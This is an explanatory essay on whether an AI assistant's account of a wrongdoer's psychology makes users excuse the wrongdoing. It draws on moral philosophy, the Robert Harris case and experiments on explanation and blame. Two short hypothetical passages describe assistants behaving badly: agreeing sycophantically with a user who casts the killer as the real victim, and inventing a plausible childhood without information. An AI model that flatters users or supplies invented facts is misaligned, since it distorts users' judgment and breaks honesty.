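# Does an AI assistant's explanation of a wrongdoer's psychology lead users to excuse the wrongdoing?

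## What it means to explain, to blame and to excuse

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude why other people do terrible things, such as why a father beat his child or why a neighbour joined a violent movement. Whether the answers make them more lenient towards the wrongdoer is partly a question for psychology, because it concerns how readers respond to an explanation, and partly one for moral philosophy, because some explanations give good grounds for leniency. Scholars worked on both parts of the question long before chatbots existed. Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, in which researchers would show an assistant's account of a third person's psychology to some participants, chosen at random, and then ask all participants how much they blame that person. Most of the evidence comes from related studies of people reading short invented stories, mock jurors, and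 users whom chatbots swayed on other moral questions.

In an invented example, a user writes that Daniel, a 22-year-old from her town, joined an armed extremist group and shot dead a man he had never met. She asks why he would do such a thing. The assistant replies with a few paragraphs about Daniel's violent father, his loneliness, the group's promises, and the afternoon a commander handed him a pistol while the others watched.

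Having read this, the user may change her mind about several things:

- whether the shooting was wrong
- how much Daniel is to blame for it
- how angry she feels at him
- how much compassion she feels for him
- what punishment she would favour

They can change separately. She could end up feeling sorry for Daniel and still want the same long sentence, or stay just as angry and decide that prison is the wrong place for him. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people give a wrongdoer's mental states different weight depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. So a reply about what Daniel believed and intended might greatly change how much she blames him but hardly change how wrong she thinks the act was.

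### Explaining, justifying, excusing, condoning, forgiving

An explanation is an account of why a person acted as they did, and it leaves open whether the act was wrong. "He shot the man because his commander told him to" and "he shot the man because he wanted to watch someone die" are both explanations, but the second would hardly excuse him. In *Explanation and Condemnation*, the philosopher Ward Jones uses plain malice of this kind to show that making sense of an act does not in itself make it harder to condemn. Whether it does so depends on the particular explanation. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2010) similarly wrote, in answer to a reader's question, that an explanation may justify an act, excuse it, give a reason to forgive it, or do none of these.

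A justification shows that an act was not wrong. If the stranger was running at a child, holding a knife, and Daniel fired to stop him, the user would have to see the shooting as a rescue rather than a murder. Nothing in Daniel's childhood could justify the shooting in this way. Nigel Pleasants (2021), in *Excuse and justification*, describes justification as this kind of reclassification, in which an act that looked forbidden turns out to be of a permitted kind.

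An excuse is a consideration that lowers blame for an act that remains wrong. Suppose instead that the commander held a second pistol to Daniel's head. Killing the stranger was still wrong, but most people would blame Daniel much less for it. On Pleasants's definition a person may have an excuse when something about their capacities or circumstances made it hard to avoid the act, or hard to know that it was wrong. Since difficulty comes in degrees, so does excuse. (The everyday retort "that's just an excuse" means the opposite, as Pleasants notes: the speaker thinks that no real excuse is there.)

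People easily confuse justification with excuse because both exculpate. Marcia Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* groups them together for that reason, and contrasts them with diplomatic immunity, a legal defence that does not exculpate. But a justification means that Daniel did nothing wrong, while an excuse presupposes that he did. A user can therefore blame Daniel less without thinking the killing any less wrong. Suppose she rates both the wrongness of the killing and Daniel's blame at 7 out of 7 before reading the reply, and afterwards rates wrongness at 7 and blame at 5. She has partly excused him without justifying the killing at all. If both ratings had dropped to 5, she would have come to see the killing itself as less wrong. A researcher who asked only about blame could not tell the two cases apart.

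Condoning means letting a wrong pass. A friend who learns what Daniel did and keeps meeting him for drinks as though nothing had happened condones the killing. Pleasants treats the word as a near-synonym of excusing, which fits how social scientists use it when they insist they do not condone what they study. But in ordinary speech the two differ, because Daniel's friend can choose not to hold the killing against him without thinking that anything made it hard to avoid.

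Forgiveness belongs to the people the wrongdoer wronged. The dead man's sister may forgive Daniel for taking her brother from her. On Pleasants's view, she cannot forgive him for what he did to her brother, and the user, who lost nothing, cannot forgive him at all. Forgiveness also doesn't depend on an explanation. The sister may forgive an act that has no excuse, and no account of Daniel's life, however good, obliges her to forgive him. An assistant's reply could plausibly change how far a bystander excuses Daniel, but not whether she forgives him.

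Blame means holding a person responsible for a wrong. It involves both a judgment that Daniel did this and it counts against him, and an emotion such as anger or indignation. Jones writes mostly about the emotions, which he ranks by strength, from indignation that prompts no action, to the urge to rebuke, to demands for an apology, compensation or imprisonment. He also points out that conflicting emotions can coexist more easily than conflicting beliefs. The user cannot sensibly believe both that Daniel fired and that he didn't, but she can pity him because his father beat him as a boy and still feel indignant that he killed someone. Jones expects the pity to weaken the indignation, or at least its effects on what she does, though he calls this a conjecture that needs empirical work.

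Holding wrongdoers accountable means regarding them as people who did wrong, could have done otherwise and owe an answer for it. This does not require anger. A judge who sentences Daniel calmly, and perhaps feels sorry for him, still holds him accountable. If the assistant's reply makes the user less indignant but no less convinced that Daniel must answer for the killing, she still holds him accountable too.

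Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate its user even when the user is wrong, could also lower the user's blame independently of the explanation. If she had hinted that Daniel was the real victim and the assistant had agreed, she might blame him less simply because the assistant supported her view.

### Kinds of explanation

The assistant could answer the question about Daniel in quite different ways. Here are four, each perhaps true:

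- "He believed the man was an informer and wanted to protect the group."
- "His father beat him for years, and he left school at fifteen without a friend."
- "The commander gave him the pistol in front of everyone, and nobody before him had refused."
- "He is a cruel person who craves admiration."

The sentence about the informer is a reason explanation, which gives the beliefs and aims for which Daniel acted. The sentence about his father is a causal-history explanation, which gives what led to those beliefs and aims, such as upbringing, genes or culture. Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. One explanation is that the boy broke a window, and another is that Jessie is a tyrant. Jessie might well have thought, "My son broke the window, so I should punish him," but she would never have thought, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him." Her tyrannical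 character may have led her to punish him, but it was not a consideration she weighed.

The same test can be applied to the replies about Daniel. He may have told himself that the man had to die because he was an informer, but he would hardly have told himself that the man had to die because Daniel's father used to beat him. The two explanations are compatible. The beatings may have left Daniel hungry for an older man's approval, which may have made him trust the commander and therefore believe the story about the informer. But an assistant could write at length about the beatings and the loneliness without mentioning any point at which Daniel made up his mind.

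A historicist narrative is a causal history that tells how formative experiences shaped an offender's bad character. Researchers who test such narratives ask readers how far the offender freely made their own character (control of self-formation) and how far they could have held back at the moment of acting (freedom of action).

Social psychologists have more often divided explanations into situational and dispositional ones. A situational explanation points to pressures in the circumstances, like the pistol changing hands in front of the group. A dispositional explanation points to the person's character, like Daniel's cruelty. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, describe this as the traditional scheme and contrast it with a theory that has several distinct modes of explanation. The two schemes classify explanations differently. "She is a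 tyrant" is both dispositional and causal history. A situational pressure can be part of the causal history, if Daniel never noticed how being watched affected him, or it can be his reason, if he fired because he thought the group would despise him for refusing. An experiment that compares situational with dispositional explanations therefore does not settle how readers respond to reasons compared with causal history.

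### An old worry

The fear that explaining a wrong will soften people towards the wrongdoer long predates chatbots. Its best-known form is the French proverb *tout comprendre, c'est tout pardonner* ("to understand everything is to forgive everything"). Jones finds those exact words no earlier than Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which he dates to 1868. Madame de Staël had written in 1807 that understanding everything makes a person very indulgent, and Goethe in 1790 that we cannot reproach what we understand. Goethe's line is about losing the ability to blame, de Staël's is about a general mildness, and the proverb is about forgiveness, which a bystander cannot grant. None of the three implies that the act was not wrong.

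In *Primo Levi's Heartbreaking, Heroic Answers to the Most Common Questions*, the writer and Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi wrote that perhaps one must not understand what happened, "because to understand is almost to justify". To understand someone, in his sense, is to put oneself in that person's place and identify with him. Levi thought no normal human being could do that with Hitler or Eichmann, and he found some relief in this. He still called knowledge "imperative", because what had happened could happen again, and he insisted that most of those who carried out the orders were ordinary men. Levi also blamed the culprits without a show of anger. He deliberately wrote in the sober language of a witness and rejected hatred as crude, but he had forgiven none of them and would forgive none who had not shown by deeds that they condemned their own crimes.

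John Major, then British prime minister, put the worry into a political slogan in February 1993, when he told the *Mail on Sunday* that "Society needs to condemn a little more and understand a little less." *Major on crime* (Macintyre, 1993) reported the interview the next day. Pleasants connects the remark with the murder of two-year-old James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys, while Macintyre places it in an argument about crimes on bail and persistent young offenders. According to *Major sets out his revolutionary credentials* (Marr, 1993), Major soon explained that he had been talking about moral language and the weakening of social restraint on bad behaviour, and had not meant that politicians should stop looking for the causes of crime. He did reject unemployment as a cause, because he thought it deeply unfair to the unemployed to class them as more likely to be criminals. Explaining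 a crime by the offender's history can cast suspicion on everyone who shares that history, including people who have committed no crime.

The historian Christopher Browning took the opposite view from Levi. He studied why the middle-aged reservists of a German police battalion shot Jewish civilians in occupied Poland, and in a preface that Pleasants quotes, he wrote, "Explaining is not excusing; understanding is not forgiving." His explanation relies heavily on the men's situation. In *Ordinary Men*, a reprinted chapter of the 1992 book, Browning (2024) stresses conformity. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and risked isolation among them, far from home. Yet between 10 and 20 per cent of the men did not become killers, and Browning bases his verdict on them. He argues that those who killed "cannot be absolved" by the thought that anyone would have done the same, because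 some refused and others stopped. Pleasants thinks that Browning's own evidence leaves more room for excuse than Browning allows. Either way, a writer can explain a crime in great detail without excusing it, but that does not show that his readers won't excuse it.

### How researchers measure blame

Researchers measure readers' judgments by turning questions like those about Daniel into rating scales. A participant reads about the shooting and then answers "How much is Daniel to blame for the man's death?" on a scale from, say, 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Other questions may ask how wrong the act was, how angry the participant feels, how much sympathy Daniel deserves and how many years he should serve. Some researchers average several answers into one score. If that score includes anger, a reader who has only calmed down and a reader who now thinks Daniel is less responsible can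 end up with the same lower number.

In a simple experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read either the facts with the explanation or the facts alone, then compare the two groups' average ratings. If the comparison group instead reads a different explanation (Daniel's cruelty rather than the pressure from his comrades), researchers can learn which explanation makes readers more lenient, but not whether either makes them more lenient than no explanation at all.

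Scales differ from study to study, so researchers often report the gap between groups as Cohen's d: the difference between the two averages, divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose that readers of the bare facts give Daniel an average blame rating of 6.0, that readers of the explanation give him 5.4, and that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.2 in each group. Then

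d = (6.0 − 5.4) / 1.2 = 0.5.

If people disagreed more and the standard deviation were 2.0, the same gap of 0.6 points would give a d of only 0.3. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at a d of 0.5, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If the scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen reader of the explanation would blame Daniel less than a randomly chosen reader of the bare facts about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

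Readers can also judge a wrongdoer severely when an explanation has a medium effect on blame. In the example, the readers who saw the explanation still put Daniel at 5.4 out of 7, so they blamed him a lot, though a little less than the other readers did. For a crime as grave as his, many participants will choose 7 whatever they have read. The scale can't record any blame beyond that, so a real difference between two explanations can shrink or disappear in the ratings. A question about years in prison leaves more room, but it measures punishment rather than blame.

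## When an explanation gives a good reason to blame less

A lower blame rating shows that a reader has become more lenient, but not whether she had good reason to. Pleasants distinguishes three possible relations between explaining a wrong and excusing it. If the relation is constitutive, to explain the wrong is itself to excuse it, which is how he reads Levi's remark about understanding. If it is normative, the explanation gives reasons why people should excuse the wrongdoer to some degree. If it is causal, the explanation makes people more lenient, whether or not they should be.

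Pleasants rejects the constitutive relation. If it held, nobody could accept an explanation of the German police massacres and still blame the policemen without contradiction, yet Browning does both. Pleasants suspects that some people believe in the relation because they think social science can show that the killers could not have acted otherwise. He answers that this claim would require a metaphysical theory of human action, which would apply to everyone who has ever acted, not just one group of perpetrators. A historian can show that the men acted under pressure, which made refusing more or less difficult.

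That leaves the other two relations open, so scholars who merely deny that explaining is excusing have settled very little. Whether explanations make people more lenient is an empirical question, and Pleasants finds the existing experiments, mainly by Arthur Miller and colleagues, suggestive but limited. From many years of teaching a course on genocide, he has the impression that roughly half of his students prefer social and situational explanations, that those students are more inclined to excuse perpetrators, and that some of them became so through what they had learned. He also observes that an explanation can have a purely causal effect on readers only while they are unaware of it. Once they notice that it is making them more lenient, they have to decide whether it should, which is a moral question.

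### Difficulty and ignorance

Pleasants's definition of excuse has two grounds, which he calls the volitional condition (it was hard to act differently) and the cognitive condition (the person did not know that the act was wrong). Extreme cases are easy to judge. For example, no reasonable person blames a man who spoons sugar into a friend's coffee without knowing that somebody has poisoned it. But ignorance can itself be a fault. Jones imagines a man who, while tidying, throws away a crumpled paper on which a woman had written her latest poem. She will resent him less than if he had meant to hurt her, but she may still think he should have looked.

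The German Order Police are a harder case. The men did not face death for refusing to shoot, and some had a commanding officer's permission to stay out of the killing. If they had faced death, Pleasants thinks it would be reasonable, but not required, to excuse them, since a victim's relative might call it cowardly to kill children and old people to save oneself. A reader may have assumed that the men faced such a threat, and learning that they didn't removes that excuse, so a fuller explanation can also raise blame.

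That leaves the social pressure Browning describes. He thinks most of the men killed reluctantly, knowing it was wrong, and he doesn't excuse them. Yet he admits that in their place he could have been "either a killer or an evader". Pleasants asks whether the men shouldn't be blamed less for giving in to pressure that Browning isn't sure he could have resisted.

Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied the same policemen and concluded that they killed willingly, believing it was right. If so, the volitional condition hardly applies, because the men were not acting against their own judgment. Many of his critics reply that his account would excuse the men on the cognitive condition, since it implies they could hardly have believed anything else. But the more firmly a man believes that his victim ought to die, the less pressure it takes to make him shoot, so strengthening one excuse weakens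 the other. If an assistant told the user both that Daniel sincerely thought the stranger deserved death and that he could barely bring himself to fire, it would suggest more excuse than the two claims together support.

Readers are also poor judges of how hard it is to refuse. Before the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments, he asked psychiatrists how many participants would give the highest electric shock. They guessed about one in a thousand, but about 65 per cent did. A reader who underestimates pressure this badly will blame too much to begin with. Pleasants recommends that she imagine herself in the perpetrators' circumstances and judge them as she would want others to judge her. He doesn't think this has to make her more lenient, because she may instead conclude that she has been too easy on herself.

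### Resentment and the objective attitude

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from emotions rather than from conditions for excuse. If someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Resentment is our response to ill will or indifference toward us, and indignation is the same response on behalf of someone else.

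Strawson thought that two kinds of plea weaken these emotions. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that the injury did not express ill will, but leave the person open to resentment on other occasions. Pleas such as "He's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" change people's whole view of the person. Philosophers often call pleas of this second kind exemptions, to distinguish them from excuses. Strawson extended them to anyone "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances", which seems to cover Daniel.

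When people accept an exemption, they tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat, cure or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson wrote that one can negotiate with such a person but only pretend to reason with him.

People can also take the objective attitude towards a normal adult, for relief from the strain of involvement, to make policy, or out of curiosity. A user who asks why Daniel killed a man may slip into it just by trying to work out what made him do it. If her anger fades for that reason, she hasn't learned anything that excuses him. The change is also not entirely kind to Daniel, because she may stop seeing him as someone who owes anybody an answer.

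### Robert Harris

Gary Watson tested Strawson's ideas on a real murderer, Robert Alton Harris. His 1987 essay, translated into French as *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (Watson, 2012), quotes at length from newspaper reports about Harris. On 5 July 1978 Harris, who was 25, and his younger brother wanted a car for a bank robbery near San Diego. They chose one in which two 16-year-old friends, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, were eating lunch. Harris forced the boys at gunpoint to drive to an isolated canyon and promised that they would not be hurt. As they walked away he shot Mayeski in the back, chased Baker down a hill and shot him four times, then came back and shot Mayeski in the head. About 15 minutes later he ate the rest of their hamburgers and laughed at his brother for feeling sick. The robbery brought in $2,000, according to the California prison department's *Executed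 Inmate Summary*. The state executed Harris in April 1992.

Harris had already killed someone before he murdered the two boys. The Seattle Times' *Man Facing Execution Was Born And Raised In Chamber Of Horrors* (1990) describes how in 1975 he turned a play fight with a neighbour into torture, dousing him with lighter fluid and tossing matches at him, and the man died. The article also includes a reason explanation for the boys' murders that does not excuse them. It quotes an investigator who saw no mystery in the murders, because a witness had testified that Harris did not want anyone left who could identify him.

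Harris's father, a violent alcoholic, suspected that Harris was another man's child and kicked his pregnant wife in the stomach. She gave birth that night, at six and a half months. She came to blame the boy for her troubles, and when he tried to touch her she pushed him away or hit him. The father beat the children and sexually abused two of the daughters, and he sometimes loaded a rifle, told the children to run, and went "hunting" for them. At 14 Harris entered federal youth detention for stealing a car. His sister Barbara said that he was raped several times there and twice cut his wrists.

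His sister remembered a gentle boy who at ten cried over the death of Bambi's mother, and who later laughed as a man while he tortured animals. A probation officer who knew the family remembered the boy killing the neighbours' cats at ten. Both memories may be accurate, but a writer who uses only the sister's will tell a simpler story, in which other people ruined an innocent child.

Watson thinks this history leaves readers torn. It explains how Harris became cruel, so it does not contradict the judgment that he was cruel. Readers feel sympathy for the boy and outrage at the man. Both responses are fitting, but readers cannot find a single attitude that fits his whole life. They may also wonder whether they would have turned out like him after such a childhood. This makes them feel less entitled to condemn him, though no less sure that what he did was evil. Watson compares this to the familiar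 feeling that it is not our place to blame someone for a fault we share.

On a view like Strawson's, it is puzzling that Harris's childhood should matter at all. Holton explains in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes, that whether we can meaningfully address a moral demand to someone depends on what he is like now, so how he came to be that way seems irrelevant. Harris's coldness was also plain before anyone heard about his father, and it made people more outraged. Watson denies that the coldness itself exempts Harris, because then being among the worst offenders would be enough to escape blame. So an explanation that cites only an offender's lack of empathy or remorse mostly repeats what people already hold against him.

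The father of one of the boys had arrested Harris for the robbery before he knew about the murders. In the Los Angeles Times (1992), he objected to a video that Harris's supporters had made for their clemency campaign, with a celebrity narrator, medical experts and a childhood photograph. He thought they were replacing the criminal with a "helpless victim". His complaint does not show that Harris's childhood was irrelevant, but a film or a chatbot's answer can dwell on that childhood until the audience forgets the adult who committed the murders and feels only sympathy, without the conflict that Watson describes.

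### From causes to excuse

A reader who excuses Harris because of his childhood may be relying on an argument like this:

1. The violence that Harris suffered as a child caused his cruelty, and his cruelty caused the murders.
2. Harris was not responsible for that violence.
3. Nobody is responsible for the effects of causes for which they are not responsible.
4. Therefore Harris was not responsible for the murders.

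If "caused" means "made inevitable", the third premise is hard to dismiss, but Harris's life story does not establish the first. One of his brothers, 13 months older and very close to him, grew up in the same house, got into the same trouble and later straightened himself out. That brother thought he might just have been luckier. He said Robert was slower, so their parents hit him more, which weakens the comparison. Watson observes, in the English wording that Holton quotes, that readers think "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!"

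If "caused" means only "influenced", the first premise is plausible, but then the third premise excuses almost everything. Influences that nobody chose affect every act, including the refusal of some of the policemen to shoot.

A defender of the argument can appeal to determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, the murders were inevitable. But so was every other murder, including those by people with happy childhoods, so determinism cannot explain why Harris in particular deserves leniency. Some philosophers accept that every murder is inevitable and conclude that nobody is ever truly to blame. Holton asks whether these incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out responsibility, could make their real point with causation alone, without relying on inevitability.

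Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true, reply that an action can be caused without being forced. Daniel's action has causes whether he shoots because the commander is holding a pistol to his head or because he believes that the stranger is an informer, but somebody forces him only in the first case. Strawson's compatibilist likewise points out that determinism would not show that nobody ever decides anything or knows what they are doing. Strawson himself holds that believing someone's behaviour had causes is not why people take the objective attitude towards him.

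Jones makes a similar distinction for particular influences. A teenager whose father hits him may hit his little brother partly because of that, and still have been able to stop himself. Jones cites the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who objected when a court acquitted a woman on the ground of premenstrual syndrome. His reason was that the vast majority of women with the syndrome do not behave as she did.

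In *Gary Watson*, Smith uses possible situations to explain what it means to say that someone could have stopped himself when he didn't. A man had the capacity for self-control but failed to use it if there are possible situations very like the actual one in which he holds back, perhaps because his attention falls on something else. A man without the capacity would hold back only in circumstances that differed much more. Watson had earlier doubted that this distinction is real, because nobody seems able to explain why a man who has the capacity fails to use it. Smith replies that there may be nothing further to explain, since people are sometimes simply irrational. If Smith is right, the parts of Harris's life story that bear on his guilt are those that show when he managed to restrain himself and when he couldn't. The reports about his childhood contain little of that.

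Watson doubts that Harris's responsibility can be traced instead to how he formed his own character. If the young Harris chose an evil path with full understanding, the self that chose it was already bad, and we would have to ask whether he was responsible for that self. If he drifted into bad habits through carelessness, his original fault was much less serious than murder. This is a problem for anyone who bases blame on people's control over how their character formed. It is equally a problem for anyone who excuses Harris because he lacked that control, since it's unclear that anybody has it in full. Experiments on determinism can test whether such arguments persuade readers, but not whether the arguments are sound.

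### Responsibility without blame

Strawson linked indignation to a readiness to see the offender suffer. Watson found this troubling and pointed to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors and made demands of them with little or no vindictiveness. Smith, who rejects retribution as barbaric, proposes that holding someone responsible means noting that he did harm without an excuse and being ready to trust him less if more such evidence comes in. On both Watson's and Smith's views, we can hold people accountable without wishing to punish them.

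The philosopher Hanna Pickard developed a related idea from clinical work with people who have personality disorders. In *Responsibility without Blame* (2011), she writes that when patients harm themselves or other people, treatment requires them to take responsibility for it, but blame from staff makes treatment less effective. She therefore separates "detached" blame, which is a judgment that the person is blameworthy, from "affective" blame, which is a hostile emotion. Clinicians can ask a patient to answer for what he did without being hostile to him.

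Pickard thinks clinicians manage to hold patients responsible without hostility largely by attending to the patients' pasts. In her view, a patient's past evokes compassion, which competes with hostility, but it does not remove responsibility or blameworthiness. So a childhood story might support accountability by making it easier to confront someone without hatred. But clinicians have training, a continuing relationship with the patient, and the task of asking him to change, which reminds them that he is responsible. A stranger who reads a few paragraphs about a killer has no such task to remind her that he is still responsible.

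### The steps of a blame judgment

The psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe offer a theory of how people arrive at blame, which they set out in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). It describes the judgments that people make, not those they ought to make. On their account people first notice that something has violated a norm, and then consider whether a person caused it and whether that person did so intentionally. For an intentional act they consider the person's reasons. For an unintentional one they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome and the capacity to do so. In Daniel's case a new piece of information could enter at any of these steps:

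| Step | What the user considers | Information that could change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Norm violation | Did something bad happen that should not have? | The report was false and the man is alive. |
| Cause | Did Daniel bring it about? | Another member fired the fatal shot. |
| Intention | Did he do it on purpose? | The pistol went off as he handed it back. |
| Reasons (if on purpose) | Why did he decide to do it? | The man was about to stab a child. |
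| Duty (if not on purpose) | Should he have prevented it? | Keeping the weapons safe was someone else's job. |
| Capacity (if not on purpose) | Could he have prevented it? | The pistol had a fault that he could not have discovered. |

The table leaves out Daniel's violent father. Having such a father may help explain why Daniel trusted the commander, but a reader who accepts that Daniel killed on purpose, and knows his reasons, has no obvious step at which to use this information. If she still blames Daniel less, her compassion may have influenced her directly, or she may have changed an earlier answer, for instance by coming to doubt that he meant to kill. Pleasants would add that even an intentional act can be very hard to avoid, so she may also have revised her view of how easily Daniel could have refused.

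### Correction or erosion

These distinctions suggest that lower blame is a correction if the explanation gives the reader true information that bears on whether to excuse the wrongdoer, such as what he knew or how hard it was for him to hold back, and her blame falls roughly as far as that information warrants. It is erosion if her blame falls without such information, or much further than the information warrants.

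If the user learns that the commander held a second pistol to Daniel's head, she should probably blame Daniel less. If her view doesn't change at all, she is making the opposite mistake and blaming him too much. But if two answers contain the same facts and she is more lenient after the longer or warmer one, the extra leniency is erosion. Leniency based on a false claim is also erosion, even if the claim would be relevant if true. An assistant with no information about Daniel's childhood could supply one that is typical of violent young men, and the user would then excuse him because of a childhood he may not have had. And if she rates the killing itself as less wrong after reading about Daniel's loneliness, she is doing something other than excusing him.

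Philosophers disagree most about how a wrongdoer's childhood should affect blame. On a strict view, Harris's childhood matters only as evidence of what he understood and could control in July 1978. He reassured the boys before killing them to protect himself, so he seems to have had plenty of control. On this view, a reader who blames him less out of pity is overlooking the facts, and the victims' families can fairly complain.

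On a more lenient view, the reader who knew only about the crime was judging Harris on a small part of his life. Watson worries that most blame is hasty in this way, because people rarely know much about the histories of those they condemn. Learning about Harris's childhood would then correct the reader's confidence that she would have done better in his place. A defender of the strict view can answer that her doubts about herself affect her standing to condemn Harris, not how much blame he deserves.

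The strict view seems stronger for Harris, because he acted so deliberately. The lenient view is more convincing where readers have misjudged how hard it was to refuse, as Milgram's psychiatrists did. Blame ratings can't show which view is right, because supporters of both expect readers to blame less and disagree about whether they should. Experimenters can, however, give some readers an explanation that contains an excusing fact and others an explanation that leaves it out. If blame falls just as far in both groups, the readers were not responding to that fact.

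## Experiments on explaining a harmful act

Miller, Gordon and Buddie (1999) tested whether explaining a harmful act makes people more lenient towards the person who did it. In the three exploratory studies reported in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty*, some participants explained a harmful act themselves and others read a psychologist's explanation of one. Producing an explanation made participants' judgments more lenient, but reading one did not, although it did affect what they thought of the psychologist.

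### Producing an explanation

Participants who explained the harmful act before judging the perpetrator were more lenient than those who judged first and explained afterwards. Miller and colleagues call this a more "condoning" attitude, but Pleasants describes the ratings as judgments of culpability, so the result is about excusing the perpetrator rather than overlooking the wrong.

The participants who judged first rated the act before explaining it, so their ratings show how people judge it without an explanation. The explainers received no new facts that might excuse the perpetrator and had only their own ideas to draw on. Their leniency therefore looks more like a weakening of their judgment than a correction of it, unless the task made them notice something in the description that the other participants had missed.

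Jones expects, on philosophical grounds, that people who improve their explanation of a wrong will condemn the wrongdoer less, and the result fits this. Miller and colleagues offer a psychological reason. People who hear about a cruel act tend to attribute it immediately to a cruel character, even if circumstances played a large part (the correspondence bias). This judgment takes almost no effort, while explaining the act takes much more, and someone who makes that effort may look past the first impression and consider the circumstances. If this is right, the people who judged more harshly did so hastily, and it isn't obvious which group judged better.

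The effect may have a more mundane explanation. The participants' anger may simply have cooled during the time they spent explaining. They may also have taken the request for an explanation as a hint that the perpetrator could be partly defended.

*Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* (2003) describes three further experiments that help address the first of these worries. In one, 324 students either had to explain a corporation's use of child labour or only read about it, and those who had to explain it condemned it less. In another, 101 students wrote either a justification of what the corporation had done or a denial that it had harmed its employees. In the third, 113 students wrote either an apology or a denial. The students who wrote justifications or apologies condoned the harm more than those who wrote denials. All of them had spent time writing on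 the company's behalf, so the difference can't easily be explained by their anger cooling.

It is surprising that the students who wrote apologies became more lenient. A student who argued that child labour keeps poor families fed may have talked herself into believing it, but a student who apologised had conceded that the company did wrong. The proposed explanation is that some kinds of account make the writer think more closely about the misdeed, whereas a denial lets her avoid it. If so, people can become more lenient about a wrong while admitting it. But these students were acting as the company's spokespeople. A user who wonders why Daniel killed a man isn't speaking for him, and may not be as inclined to take his side.

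### Reading an explanation

In the reading task, some participants read a situational explanation of harmful behaviour and others read a dispositional one of the same behaviour. Readers of the situational explanation thought the researcher was more forgiving of the perpetrators, but they didn't become more lenient themselves. Miller and two co-authors returned to this finding in a 2002 chapter on the Holocaust, which Pleasants quotes, and wrote that participants had "essentially ignored the situational implications" when they gave their own judgments.

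This is modest evidence that a few paragraphs about Daniel's comrades will not lead readers to excuse him.

The experiment compared two explanations, so both groups of readers might have been more lenient than people who read only the facts. Pleasants also notes that Miller and colleagues do not seem to have asked participants whether they found the explanation convincing. Someone who doesn't believe that group pressure made Daniel shoot has no reason to blame him less because of it.

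Pleasants's main objection is that understanding a theory of why people do terrible things usually takes a lot of study, so participants who have only a few minutes to take one in can't show how it would eventually affect them. He would like to see an experiment in which people work actively with situational explanations over an extended period. The students on his genocide course come close to this, but they chose the course, and none were randomly assigned to a version without the situational theories.

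### Readers, producers and chatbot users

None of these participants used a chatbot, so applying the results to AI assistants requires inference. A user who asks only one question about Daniel and reads the answer is much like Miller's readers. Pleasants's objection matters less for her because she, like them, spends only a few minutes on the explanation. If the comparison holds, she will blame Daniel about as much as before, though she may think the assistant is lenient toward him.

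Another user might spend an hour on the question, suggesting that Daniel was lonely, asking whether loneliness is enough to make someone kill, then dropping the idea and trying another. She does part of the explaining herself, so she may respond more like Miller's producers. But the assistant still writes most of the sentences, and the experiments don't show how much of the explaining a person has to do before her judgment shifts.

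The order of explaining and judging is different too. Miller's more lenient participants explained the act before they judged it. Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023) point out in *Law and Order* that in court and in public opinion, people typically hear mitigating information only after they have heard about the offence. A user who asks why Daniel killed someone already knows that he did, and has probably formed an opinion of him. Miller's participants who judged first were in a similar position, but they gave their ratings before they explained anything, so the experiment can't show whether explaining an act softens a judgment that someone has already made.

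### Taking the explainer for an excuser

The psychologist Susan Fiske writes that "the public assumes that the understanding excuses the doing", and Pleasants thinks she is probably right. Miller's participants seem to have assumed something like this about the researcher. Pleasants points out, however, that the evidence shows only that participants attributed a lenient attitude to the person who gave the explanation, although Miller and colleagues sometimes write as if participants had seen an excuse in the explanation itself. A reader can think that a psychologist wants to excuse Daniel without thinking that the explanation gives any grounds for it.

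In *Do people resist social-psychological perspectives on wrongdoing?* (2009), Newman and Bakina compared reactions to dispositional and situational explanations with reactions to interactionist ones, which combine the person and the situation. An interactionist explanation of Daniel's behaviour might be that he craved approval and the commander handed him the pistol in front of the men whose approval he wanted. According to a later summary by Miller, which Pleasants cites, participants who opposed exonerating perpetrators favoured the interactionist explanation most and the situational one least.

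This suggests that people's moral views affect which explanations they accept. A user determined not to excuse Daniel may therefore dismiss an answer about group pressure, while a user who already pities him may find it convincing. So if researchers found that people who accept situational explanations are more lenient, they could not conclude that the explanations caused the leniency. Pleasants agrees that moral views often shape which explanation people accept, but he doubts that they always do.

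Whether people suspect an explainer of excusing the wrongdoer may also depend on culture. In *How People React To Social Psychological Accounts of Wrongdoing*, a thesis that Newman supervised, Tang (2012) had Chinese and American participants read about two hypothetical studies of wrongdoing, in which either the situation or personality seemed to account for the behaviour. Participants then rated the wrongdoer's responsibility, first as they saw it themselves and then as they thought the psychologists would. For example, a participant who gave a rating of 6 out of 7 and guessed that the psychologists would give a 4 would think the psychologists were excusing the wrongdoer.

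American participants saw this kind of gap when the explanation was situational, but not when it was about personality. Chinese participants reported no such gap for either explanation. Their two ratings could have matched because both were harsh, so this doesn't show that they were more lenient. Among the Americans, the gap was related to how much they agreed with the psychologists' conclusions about human behaviour. People seem to suspect only some explanations of being excuses, and to be more likely to suspect one they don't believe.

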